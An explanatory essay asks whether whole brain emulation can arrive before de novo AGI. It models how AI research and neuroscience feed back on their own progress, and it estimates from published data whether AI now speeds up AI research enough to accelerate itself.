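# Feedback in AI research and in neuroscience, and whether brain emulation can arrive first

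## What is brain emulation, and why would anyone want it before AGI?

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour and thought. Nobody has done this for any animal, even a worm with only 302 neurons. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe several reasons people want it. Scientists hope to learn how perception and memory arise from circuits, and clinicians would like a quick way to test psychiatric treatments. There is also a hope that a machine modelled on the human brain would be easier to align with human values.

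That hope makes emulation a rival to the usual way of building intelligent machines. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine that can do the intellectual work people do. Most people trying to build one rely on engineering and training, which would produce *de novo* AGI, or general intelligence that doesn't copy any particular brain. A system that borrows a few principles from neuroscience still counts as de novo, because those principles need not produce anything like a human mind.

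Some people would therefore like to speed up emulation so that it arrives before de novo AGI. Deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others, so that the safer ones come first, is called differential technological development. Whether this plan works depends on how fast the two fields move relative to each other. AI tools now change the speed of both, and some suspect that they help AI research far more than neuroscience.

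### What an emulation has to reproduce

In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom distinguished emulation from simulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original when it gets the same inputs and starting conditions, however it works internally. An emulation gives the same outputs because it has the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. A true emulation would recall the memory or report that there was none.

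To get from a living brain to an emulation, researchers need three capabilities.

Researchers first record the activity of neurons, which they can only do while the animal is alive. They use electrodes to pick up the electrical signals of nearby neurons, or a microscope to film neurons that glow when active. The recordings show how strongly and how often each neuron fires, and researchers later test the model against them.

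Researchers then map the brain's wiring. This step, called connectomics, destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the images, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading.

The remaining step is to model each neuron as a set of equations with adjustable parameters, such as how fast it recovers after firing. Modellers tune these parameters until the artificial neurons behave like the recorded ones. They can then check the model against recordings they didn't use for tuning, or connect it to a simulated body and see how it behaves.

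This list makes recording from living brains a separate requirement, which an older list did not. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarized in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, listed scanning, translating the scans into a model, and having enough hardware to run it. Recording is now listed separately because a wiring map leaves so much open, while hardware has become less of an obstacle for small brains. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that a single chip of the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times what the worm needs. Modellers instead lack the data to set the parameters.

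Researchers also don't know how much detail an emulation needs. Non-neuronal cells, hormones, the many chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and dozens of different proteins in the cell membrane may all matter. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition leaves the level of detail open, but anyone building an emulation has to choose one. If they choose wrong, they could scan a brain and find out afterwards that the scan missed something essential.

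### How far it has got

The worm *C. elegans* got its first wiring map in 1986, and there are now about ten complete ones. Nobody has yet emulated the worm, partly because its neurons are hard to record while it moves. Its head swings nearly twice its own width every second. Schons reports that the best recordings capture about half the neurons when the worm cannot move and less than a third when it can. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic crawling but cannot learn.

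The fruit fly has the best brain map. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google, the Janelia Research Campus and collaborators published in September 2026. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it includes more neurons than any earlier brain map. The nerve cord is useful to modellers because it carries the signals that move the body.

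Models of the fly are much cruder than the map. In the best-known one, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 using an earlier connectome, every neuron has identical settings. According to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), the strength of each connection comes straight from the wiring map, multiplied by a single constant that the team found by trial and error. Surprisingly, when the modellers fed in a sugar signal, the resulting activity resembled recordings from real flies, though they had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed a full fly emulation in a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from Shiu's paper, and the company had not released its new work linking the brain to the body.

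The September map then prompted online videos in which virtual flies played computer games. Mineault looked at the code he could find and found that most of the demos do not run the whole loop from sensation to movement through the fly's own wiring. Some rely on a flexible learning system added on top of the connectome to play the game, and the maker of the rhythm-game demo said it was overtrained on one track. "We have not uploaded flies", Mineault writes. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the demos are at most simulations that include a connectome.

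Larval zebrafish may overtake the fly. They are transparent, so a microscope can follow activity in around 80 per cent of the brain. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single larva and then scanned the same animal's brain, giving modellers both structure and activity from one individual, which they almost never have. Schons expected the finished wiring map during 2026. In September Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread version as upcoming, but a preliminary dataset linking activity to structure is available.

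The largest dense reconstruction of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre. It contains about 120,000 of the brain's 70 million neurons, and proofreaders have corrected only a small fraction of those 120,000. Recordings reach about a million neurons, and models cover parts of the brain, such as a column of visual cortex.

Researchers have also mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole, in which proofreaders have finished 104 neurons. In 2024, a team at Fudan University ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of the human brain on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. The run tested computers more than neuroscience, because the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron several times too few connections.

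At every scale, most models keep the strengths of their connections fixed, so they can react but cannot learn or form memories. The workforce is also tiny. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

### The idea of putting emulation first

The wish to have emulation before AGI is older than most of these results. *Superintelligence* treated emulation as one of several routes to machines that far exceed human ability, and as achievable through steady progress. When Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, 46 per cent of the respondents from AGI conferences included emulation, but none of those from the list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers did. Steven Byrnes (2023) recalls in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that people who worried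 about AI risk traditionally thought it would be desirable for emulation to come first, but unrealistic.

Interest revived in 2023, when Sandberg chaired a Foresight Institute workshop on whether a coordinated effort could speed up emulation. The Institute says this was because many people had come to expect AGI sooner, and some of them wondered whether a push on neurotechnology could still change which technology arrived first. A shorter wait for AGI makes a safer alternative more attractive but leaves less time to build one.

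The case for emulation first is that a faithful copy of a decent person would care about what that person cares about, because the processes that produce those values would be running inside it. Nobody would have to specify human values or train them into an alien system. Its behaviour would also be familiar. As Byrnes puts it, "we kinda know what we're getting", and people have much more practice at noticing when a human mind goes wrong than when a machine does. One proposed use, which the researcher known as davidad presented at the workshop, is to copy people who work on AI safety and run them faster. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue from later that year between davidad, Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart and a host, explores what this would take. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which opposes the research because its partial results might help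 AI developers, grants that a true emulation would be mostly aligned.

All of this holds for a true emulation, and the first ones may not qualify. If researchers cannot measure how neurons learn, they will be tempted to fill the gap with machine learning. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that such a hybrid might pass for a human over thirty seconds and then drift, as learning rules that no human ever had reshape it. Even without that drift, a copy with slightly wrong learning rules might differ from its original as much as a person on long-term medication differs from their unmedicated self, or more, since common drugs, lack of sleep and minor genetic differences all alter memory or mood. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a sceptical memo from 2026, warns of producing someone "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy might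 not be trustworthy, because plenty of humans are not, and no human has ever lived as software that can be duplicated and edited. Schons expects early human models to combine data from many brains, in which case they would not be copies of a trusted person, and it is unclear whose values they would have.

The other main objection is that someone could still build de novo AGI after emulation arrives, so the world would have to get through two transitions instead of one. Defenders can answer that emulated researchers would use the interval to make AGI safer. The length of that interval depends partly on whether emulations could satisfy the demand for machine intelligence, and on the sceptical memo's figures they could not. A single emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips and run at no more than about five times human speed, so an hour of its work would cost 40 to 200 times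 as much as an hour of a senior professional's. These figures deserve some caution because, according to the memo's opening note, the appendices containing the full calculation are mostly the work of the AI model Claude. Still, the gap is so wide that moderate errors would not close it. Emulations that expensive would hardly ease the pressure to build de novo AGI, and the memo concludes that emulation has a role only if the world has agreed to halt AI development in the meantime.

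Someone could accept both objections and still prefer emulation first, as the lesser risk. That preference matters in practice only if emulation can be developed before AGI.

### The asymmetry as four premises

The argument that AI tools work against the emulation-first plan runs as follows.

1. AI speeds up AI research. Better AI tools help researchers to build still better AI tools.
2. AI speeds up neuroscience less, because much of the work consists of physical steps on biological tissue.
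3. Neuroscience gains do not return to speed up neuroscience. Knowing more about brains does not yield better tools for studying brains.
4. So better AI tools widen AI's lead over emulation.

No single writer seems to have set out all four together, so this version of the argument is reconstructed from several. The idea behind premise 1 is old. *Superintelligence* discusses a "seed AI", a modest system that becomes impressive by repeatedly improving its own design. Schons has recently stated premise 2 clearly, expecting AI to bring extraordinary acceleration in places but doubting that the gains will multiply across a pipeline with dozens of dependent steps, where chemistry and physics limit the speed. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* lists similar slow parts: building equipment, running experiments, and working out what one has overlooked.

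Premise 4 can be false if "lead" means the number of years between AGI and emulation, which is a natural reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at today's speed AGI is 10 years away and emulation is 30. If better tools immediately made AI research five times as fast and neuroscience twice as fast, AGI would be 2 years away and emulation 15. The gap would shrink from 20 years to 13, even though AI research sped up far more. The ratio would still grow, because emulation would take 7.5 times as long as AGI instead of 3 times as long.

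The emulation-first plan depends on the ratio of the time emulation needs to the time AGI needs, because that is the factor by which supporters would have to speed up emulation, beyond what the tools do, for it to arrive at the same time as AGI. If AGI needs a time *T*ₐ at today's speed and emulation *T*ₑ, and the tools multiply the two speeds by *m*ₐ and *m*ₑ, then the required factor is (*T*ₑ/*T*ₐ) × (*m*ₐ/*m*ₑ). It rises whenever the tools help AI research more than they help neuroscience. If they helped both equally, AGI and emulation would both arrive sooner, but the required factor would not change.

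So a single round of better tools makes the plan harder even if premise 3 is false, but premise 3 matters over many rounds. Improvements in AI speed up further AI research, while neuroscience, if the premise is right, has nothing comparable to help it catch up. Premise 3 is also the premise that has been defended least in writing. Zanichelli and colleagues describe something that looks like a counterexample, a "virtuous self-correcting loop" in which experimenters use the failures of a brain model to decide what to measure next. This does not make the measurements themselves faster, but it could save a field years of measuring the wrong things.

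## When does progress in a field speed up its own further progress?

Almost every field has some feedback loop. Programmers use existing tools to write new ones, and toolmakers use precise machines to build more precise ones. Most of these fields never accelerate by themselves, so the existence of a loop is weak evidence that a field will. To assess Premise 3, the claim that neuroscience gains do not return to neuroscience, we therefore need to quantify how strong a loop must be before a field accelerates by itself, and what happens to a field that has no such loop but borrows tools from one that does.

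### One field

Let *A* stand for the level of AI technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin with algorithmic efficiency: if researchers can train a model to a given standard with half the computing power they used to need, *A* has doubled. The simplest equation for its progress is

d*A*/d*t* = *a*·*A*^*p*

The left side is the speed at which *A* rises. The constant *a* covers everything outside the loop, such as the number of researchers and the supply of chips. The exponent *p* is an elasticity, so when *A* rises by one per cent, the speed of progress changes by *p* per cent. It is a net figure, because existing technology helps researchers but the remaining discoveries are harder. If these diminishing returns outweigh the help, *p* is negative.

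Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *a*·*A*^(*p*−1), so the critical value of *p* is 1. If *p* is below 1, the growth rate falls as *A* rises, and *A* keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* equals 1, the growth rate is constant and *A* grows exponentially. If *p* is above 1, the growth rate rises with *A*, and this acceleration sustains itself even if nobody adds researchers or chips.

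The difference is easiest to see in doubling times. Each doubling takes 2^(1−*p*) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first takes a year:

| *p* | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | about 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | about 3.3 years |

At *p* = 1.5 the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 3.4 years, at which point *A* becomes infinite. No real technology can do that, so the equation must stop applying before then. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration is the weaker condition that the growth rate keeps rising without outside help, and it can hold for a while and then end.

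In one famous historical case, the human population doubled in less and less time. According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), it took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, and the next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and had more ideas about how to farm it. Population growth has since slowed, which fits Forethought's view that acceleration is always just one part of an S-shaped curve.

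### How strong is a loop?

In AI research, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of such a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps.

Suppose, for illustration, that a one per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.5 per cent more capable, and a one per cent gain in capability speeds up algorithmic research by 0.6 per cent. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Because these elasticities multiply, one weak step weakens the entire loop, and a step with an elasticity of zero eliminates the feedback.

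Algorithms also affect later research in ways that don't pass through AI assistants. A researcher may build on an earlier idea, or find that the obvious ideas have already been used. If this direct effect has an elasticity of 0.4, then *p* is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. In this example, AI helps to improve AI, yet progress slows down in percentage terms. The effect through AI assistants would have to be more than twice as strong, above 0.6, for the field to reach self-sustaining acceleration.

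One should expect a direct effect below 1. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so those industries have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. In AI, whether progress speeds up further progress depends on how much the loop through AI assistants adds.

### What Good's argument leaves out

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

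An explosion would not follow from Good's premises. They hold in every row of the table above, including *p* = 0.5, where each generation of machines designs a better one forever but ten doublings still take 75 years. The total improvement could even have a limit. If one machine beats its predecessor by 10 points on some scale, the next by 5, the next by 2.5 and so on, the machines keep getting better but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Good also needed a premise about how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Cunningham and colleagues make the same correction, noting that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or if some step in the loop becomes a bottleneck.

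An earlier essay, Good (1962), comes closer to supplying the missing premise. Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. He thought a small percentage increase in cost would then be enough for a "baby Newton", which people could teach about its own construction and ask to design a larger and more economical machine. An explosion would be plausible if steps beyond Newton cost as little, but Good's guess is about costs within the human range, and his argument needs one about costs above it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* later recast Good's claim as a question about the growth rate that results from reinvesting cognition in producing more cognition. That framing seems right to me because it makes the question one of measurement rather than logic.

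A machine far better than every human might speed up research enormously, as Good's defenders can reply, but that would raise *a* rather than *p*. Suppose automation made research ten times as fast at *p* = 0.5. The first doubling would take five weeks instead of a year, and all ten would take seven and a half years instead of 75, but each doubling would still take 1.41 times as long as the one before. People living through the first few might well call it an explosion, so Good could be right that there would be an upheaval even if he was wrong about the mechanism.

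Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates speed from self-amplification in much the same way. His model compares the gain in research productivity from better AI with the rate at which research gets harder. A small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the ratio of the two is above 1, and fades if it is below 1. On the logarithmic scale he uses for capability, this threshold is the same as *p* = 1. In his simplest model, adding chips or researchers speeds up progress without changing the ratio. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, and a field could cross the threshold before anyone noticed it speeding up.

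Burtsev also includes a delay, because a new model cannot help with research until someone has trained and tested it. The delay limits how fast the loop can run. With a ratio of 1.5 and a six-month development cycle, a small head start can grow by at most half every six months, however many chips a company buys. The delay also removes the infinity, since the research in each cycle can draw only on models from an earlier one.

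### Adding a second field

Now let *N* stand for the tools and methods that emulation needs, such as those for recording neurons, mapping their connections and fitting models to them. A pair of equations can describe both fields:

d*A*/d*t* = *a*·*A*^*p*·*N*^φ

d*N*/d*t* = *b*·*N*^*q*·*A*^ψ

The exponent *q* plays the same role for emulation tools as *p* does for AI, and *b* represents outside inputs, such as neuroscientists and microscopes. The Greek letters measure spillovers between the two fields. A one per cent improvement in AI speeds up work on emulation tools by ψ (psi) per cent, and a one per cent improvement in emulation tools speeds up AI research by φ (phi) per cent. This pair of equations is an illustration based on published growth models, and the values below are invented.

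In its full form, premise 3 claims that better emulation tools do not directly speed up further work on emulation tools (*q* = 0). It also claims that they do not improve AI (φ = 0), so they cannot speed up neuroscience indirectly through AI's effect on it (ψ).

When *p* and *q* are both below 1, neither field can accelerate alone. Together they can, if

φψ > (1−*p*)(1−*q*)

AI's growth rate rises only if the boost from emulation tools (φ times the growth rate of *N*) exceeds the slowdown from AI's own diminishing returns ((1−*p*) times the growth rate of *A*). Likewise, the growth rate of *N* rises only if ψ times the growth rate of *A* exceeds (1−*q*) times the growth rate of *N*. Multiplying these two inequalities cancels the growth rates and leaves the condition above. When that condition holds, the two growth rates move towards a ratio at which both inequalities are true, so both fields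 eventually accelerate.

With *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0 and ψ = 0.5, the right side is 0.5, so φ would have to exceed 1. A one per cent improvement in emulation tools would then have to speed up AI research by more than one per cent, which is a large effect to expect from tools such as microscopes. If *p* were 0.9 instead, AI research would be closer to accelerating on its own and would need less from neuroscience, so a φ just above 0.2 would be enough.

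If φ is zero, the left side is zero, so the condition cannot hold. *N* drops out of the equation for AI, so neuroscience adds nothing to the loop. AI then accelerates only if its own *p* is above 1.

### Why chips are different from brain maps

Progress in software and progress in computer hardware speed each other up. Better chips can run more AI researchers, who write better software, and better software makes AI better at designing chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) analyses networks in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. In its model, growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity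 within six years. That simulation also includes an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research, so the result doesn't come only from technologies improving each other.

Forethought's rule for combining feedback loops follows from the two-field condition. The rule uses *r*, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. A field whose output can do its own research accelerates if *r* is above 1, and when several such fields support one another, Forethought adds their values of *r*. If software and chip design each had an *r* of 0.6, neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, because the sum is 1.2. The two-field condition gives the same result if AI does all the research in both fields and doubling either technology doubles the effective number of AI researchers. In that case φ and ψ are both 1, and *p* and *q* are both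 2 − 1/*r*, or one third. The left side of the condition is 1, which exceeds the right side, 0.44.

The rule doesn't apply to emulation tools. A faster electron microscope does not let anyone run more AI researchers, so φ would have to come from another source, perhaps discoveries about the brain that suggest better algorithms. Emulation tools also have no obvious counterpart to the revenue from AI products. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, AI companies already use growing revenue to buy more chips and data, which strengthens AI's feedback loop in addition to any effect of better algorithms.

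Cunningham and colleagues describe a closer match for emulation. They distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only the narrow abilities feed back into algorithmic progress, so the condition for accelerating that progress does not include the broad ones. They say the broad abilities "dangle". When φ is zero, emulation tools dangle in the same sense.

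Emulation is at a disadvantage because its tools improve only when somebody does further research on them. AI can speed up that research, but it still takes time. By contrast, the same AI models have both broad and narrow abilities, so better algorithms improve both at once, unless something such as a shortage of data weakens the connection.

### What a dangling field inherits

A field can grow quickly even if its progress does nothing to speed up AI. Suppose that φ is zero and *A* grows at a steady rate *g*. The growth rate of *N* then settles at ψ*g*/(1−*q*), because the field's diminishing returns would slow any faster growth and help from AI would speed up any slower growth. If *A* doubles every year, ψ is 0.5 and *q* is 0, emulation tools eventually double every two years. If AI stopped improving, they would improve by the same amount each year, so each doubling would take twice as long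 as the one before.

So neuroscience could still progress exponentially even if premise 3 were entirely true. *N* could even grow faster than *A*. With *q* = 0.6 and the same ψ, *N*'s growth rate would settle at 1.25 times *A*'s. This wouldn't prove that emulation was ahead, because doubling *A* and doubling *N* are not equal steps towards their respective goals.

The growth rate of *N* also takes time to settle. If emulation tools are improving by 2 per cent a year when AI starts doubling every year, their first doubling takes more than eight years, during which *A* doubles eight times. Without AI's growth, that first doubling would take 50 years. Later doublings of *N* come faster and approach the two-year pace.

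How well *N* keeps up depends heavily on AI's own exponent. In the long run, the growth rate of *N* as a multiple of AI's tends to

(ψ + 1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)

as long as this is positive and *q* is below 1. Keep ψ at 0.5 and *q* at 0. If *p* is 0.5, the multiple is 1, and both technologies end up growing with the square of time. If *p* is 1, the multiple is a half, and at 1.25 it is only a quarter. Neuroscience gets the same help from each one per cent improvement in AI throughout. What changes is the time between improvements. When AI progress is slowing, researchers have longer to use each generation of AI tools before the next one arrives.

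AI's lead widens mainly because *p* is large, and a positive φ would not narrow it. If better emulation tools did speed up AI research, the denominator in the formula would become φ + 1 − *q*, and the multiple would shrink. With *p* = 1, *q* = 0 and ψ = 0.5, raising φ from zero to 0.5 cuts the multiple from a half to a third. Neuroscience would advance faster in absolute terms because AI would be accelerating, but it would fall further behind AI. How premise 3 fails therefore matters a great deal to someone who wants emulation first, because a larger *q* helps emulation keep up but a larger φ puts it further behind.

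### When AI runs away

If *p* is above 1, *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. If *q* is below 1 and ψ is smaller than *p* − 1, *N* is still finite at that date, even though AI speeds up neuroscience without limit as the date approaches.

If *p* = 1.5, ψ = 0.25 and *q* = 0, each doubling of *A* takes 0.71 times as long as the last, while work on emulation tools goes 1.19 times as fast. Neuroscience therefore makes 0.71 × 1.19, or 0.84, times as much progress during each doubling as it did during the one before. Because these amounts shrink by a constant factor, they add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many doublings. If ψ were above 0.5, the amounts would grow instead, and *N* would increase without limit along with *A*.

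In this example, by the runaway date, when AI becomes infinitely good, emulation tools have gained only twice what they would have gained with AI frozen at its starting level. To see this, let *A* start at 1, and let *s* be the fraction of the time to the runaway date that has passed. Then *A* equals 1/(1−*s*)², and work on emulation tools runs at 1/√(1−*s*) times its original speed. Between *s* = 0 and *s* = 1, this speed averages exactly twice the original. If AI's first doubling takes a year and emulation tools begin by improving at 2 per cent a year, the runaway comes after 3.4 years, and the tools are then about 14 per cent better instead of 7.

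The result does not depend on *A* becoming infinite. By the time *A* has risen a hundredfold, nine tenths of the period has passed, and emulation tools have gained about 1.5 times what they would have gained without AI's progress. Work on them accelerates, but it becomes very fast only near the end, when hardly any time is left.

Near the threshold, the gain is very sensitive to ψ. For *q* = 0, the gain is (*p*−1)/(*p*−1−ψ) times what it would have been with AI frozen. At *p* = 1.5, this factor is 2 when ψ is 0.25, 5 when ψ is 0.4, and 10 when ψ is 0.45. Modest errors in estimating how much AI helps neuroscience could therefore change the answer.

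Mathematicians have studied equations of this form for other reasons. Del Pezzo and Ferreira (2022), in *Non-simultaneous blow-up for a system with local and non-local diffusion*, analyse two quantities that boost themselves and each other while spreading through space. In the notation used here, they prove that neither can reach infinity in finite time if both of their own exponents are below 1 and the product of the spillovers is at most (1−*p*)(1−*q*). They also prove that one quantity can reach infinity in finite time while the other stays bounded if its own exponent exceeds 1 plus its spillover to the other, which is again the condition ψ < *p* − 1. The theorem supports the arithmetic but is not evidence about AI, because research has no real counterpart to the spatial terms.

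Their theorem covers spillovers in both directions, so a positive φ would not necessarily let emulation arrive first. Without the spatial terms, a positive φ cannot do so, because it would make AI run away sooner and leave emulation tools with less progress by that date.

*N* stays finite because the total contribution from *A*, which is *A*^ψ added up over time, is finite. *Blow-up vs. global existence for a Fujita-type Heat exchanger system* (2023) leaves the corresponding question open for a related pair of equations, but suggests that a similar total may determine the answer.

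### What the equations leave out

The biggest simplification is treating the exponents as constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of algorithm design more than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that later stall. If a training process has two necessary parts that each use one unit of computing power, and AI cuts one part's use a thousandfold without changing the other, the total falls from 2 units to 1.001. Overall efficiency has not quite doubled, and *p* falls as the unimproved part comes to account for most of the total. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. In Burtsev's model, self-amplification likewise ends as researchers near the limits of a given approach, though a major discovery could move those limits.

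A stall would help emulation if it came before AGI. If *A* rose ten-thousandfold and then stopped, and ψ were 0.25, work on emulation tools would run at ten times its original speed for as long as the stall lasted. Neuroscientists would then have time to use what they had gained from the rise in *A*.

Elsewhere, the same simplification overstates how much neuroscience could speed up. A constant ψ implies that good enough AI could speed up the work without limit, but tissue still takes time to fix, cut and image. If one step keeps its present speed, it eventually becomes a bottleneck and ψ falls towards zero. Representing all emulation tools with one number hides this problem, because great progress in tracing neurons cannot make up for missing recordings.

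The equations also treat *a* and *b* as fixed, although governments, companies and donors can change both. In the runaway example, doubling *b* from the start would double what emulation tools gain by the runaway date, which is as much as all of AI's progress contributes.

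## How strongly does AI now speed up AI research?

Few people now dispute that AI helps researchers build better AI, but it is unclear whether it helps enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. That depends on how much research a more capable model adds. AI companies publish very little data on this, but Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate from public data.

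### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compiles it by combining models' scores on many tests into one scale. A single test wouldn't be enough, because companies rarely run all their models on the same tests, and a test no longer distinguishes between models once they get nearly everything right. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

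The calculation takes each step of the feedback loop in turn, starting with how much research improves algorithms. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of training algorithms was tripling every year. The number of researchers and the supply of chips were also roughly tripling. So each doubling of research effort produced about one doubling of efficiency, which gives a return to research of 1.

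Better algorithms then make models more capable. In Epoch's data, the index rises by about 4.5 points each time the computing power used for training doubles (about 6.5 points per unit on a natural logarithmic scale). Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, because it lets a company get twice as much out of the same chips.

Nobody has measured the remaining step, from more capable models back to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how large it would have to be. The three steps multiply. With a return of 1 and a response of 6.5, the loop sustains itself if each index point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, to research effort. At exactly that level, a doubling of efficiency would add 4.5 points, those points would double research effort, and the extra effort would buy another doubling of efficiency. (The 15 per cent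 compounds continuously, which is why four and a half points are enough.)

The actual figure comes from a survey in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's document describing the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown any gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. On this estimate, a doubling of efficiency leads to only another 0.56 of a doubling. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research almost twelve times as productive.

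### Could the estimate be wrong?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The engineers were judging their own productivity, which people do badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They had better tools than the programmers in the trial, but even a true twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per index point.

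The fourfold figure also covers only engineers' work, which is one input to research. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and computing makes up most of the rest. If a company divides its budget efficiently, making its staff 1 per cent more productive raises research effort by about a third of 1 per cent, in proportion to their share of spending. Making them four times as productive would then multiply research effort by only about 1.6, which is 3 per cent per index point. Cunningham and colleagues mention this problem but do not adjust for it.

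The threshold may also be closer than it looks, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now adds more than it used to. GPT-5's improvements on GPT-4 helped researchers far more than GPT-2's improvements on GPT-1 did. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the latest eight points, each of those would have added about 17 per cent, enough for the loop to sustain itself.

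The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that rate differ widely. The table below repeats the calculation for several published rates, assuming that research inputs triple every year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
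| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold rate, a 2026 estimate also by Ho, covers the whole training process, whereas the threefold rate covers only pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If both the tenfold rate and the fourfold productivity gain are right, the loop already sustains itself. After the adjustment for salaries, however, the gain of 3 per cent per point falls short of every threshold in the table. The conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is therefore better supported, but it depends on a survey and a spending estimate that could both be wrong.

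### What AI companies measure

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include senior figures at Anthropic and OpenAI, cites this as evidence that AI is rapidly automating AI research. But programming is only part of a researcher's job. If it took up half of researchers' time and AI made it instantaneous, research would go only twice as fast. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but when code takes less effort to write, people write code that they would not have bothered with before.

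Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring research. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the company divided its work on models into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of this work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It has published only totals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 26 per cent is routine chores or the tasks that limit the pace of research.

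Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, it may imply only a modest speed-up. Suppose AI did that share of the work instantly and the staff moved to the remaining 74 per cent. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, it would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Tadepalli's central assumption is that researchers can to some extent do more of the tasks AI has taken over in place of the others, which raises the limit to about 2.2. The true speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks it does not lead, but the index does not count that help.

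OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must therefore have started below 1 per cent. The increase suggests that OpenAI finds these systems useful, but it measures computing use, and the additional computing could be producing smaller and smaller gains.

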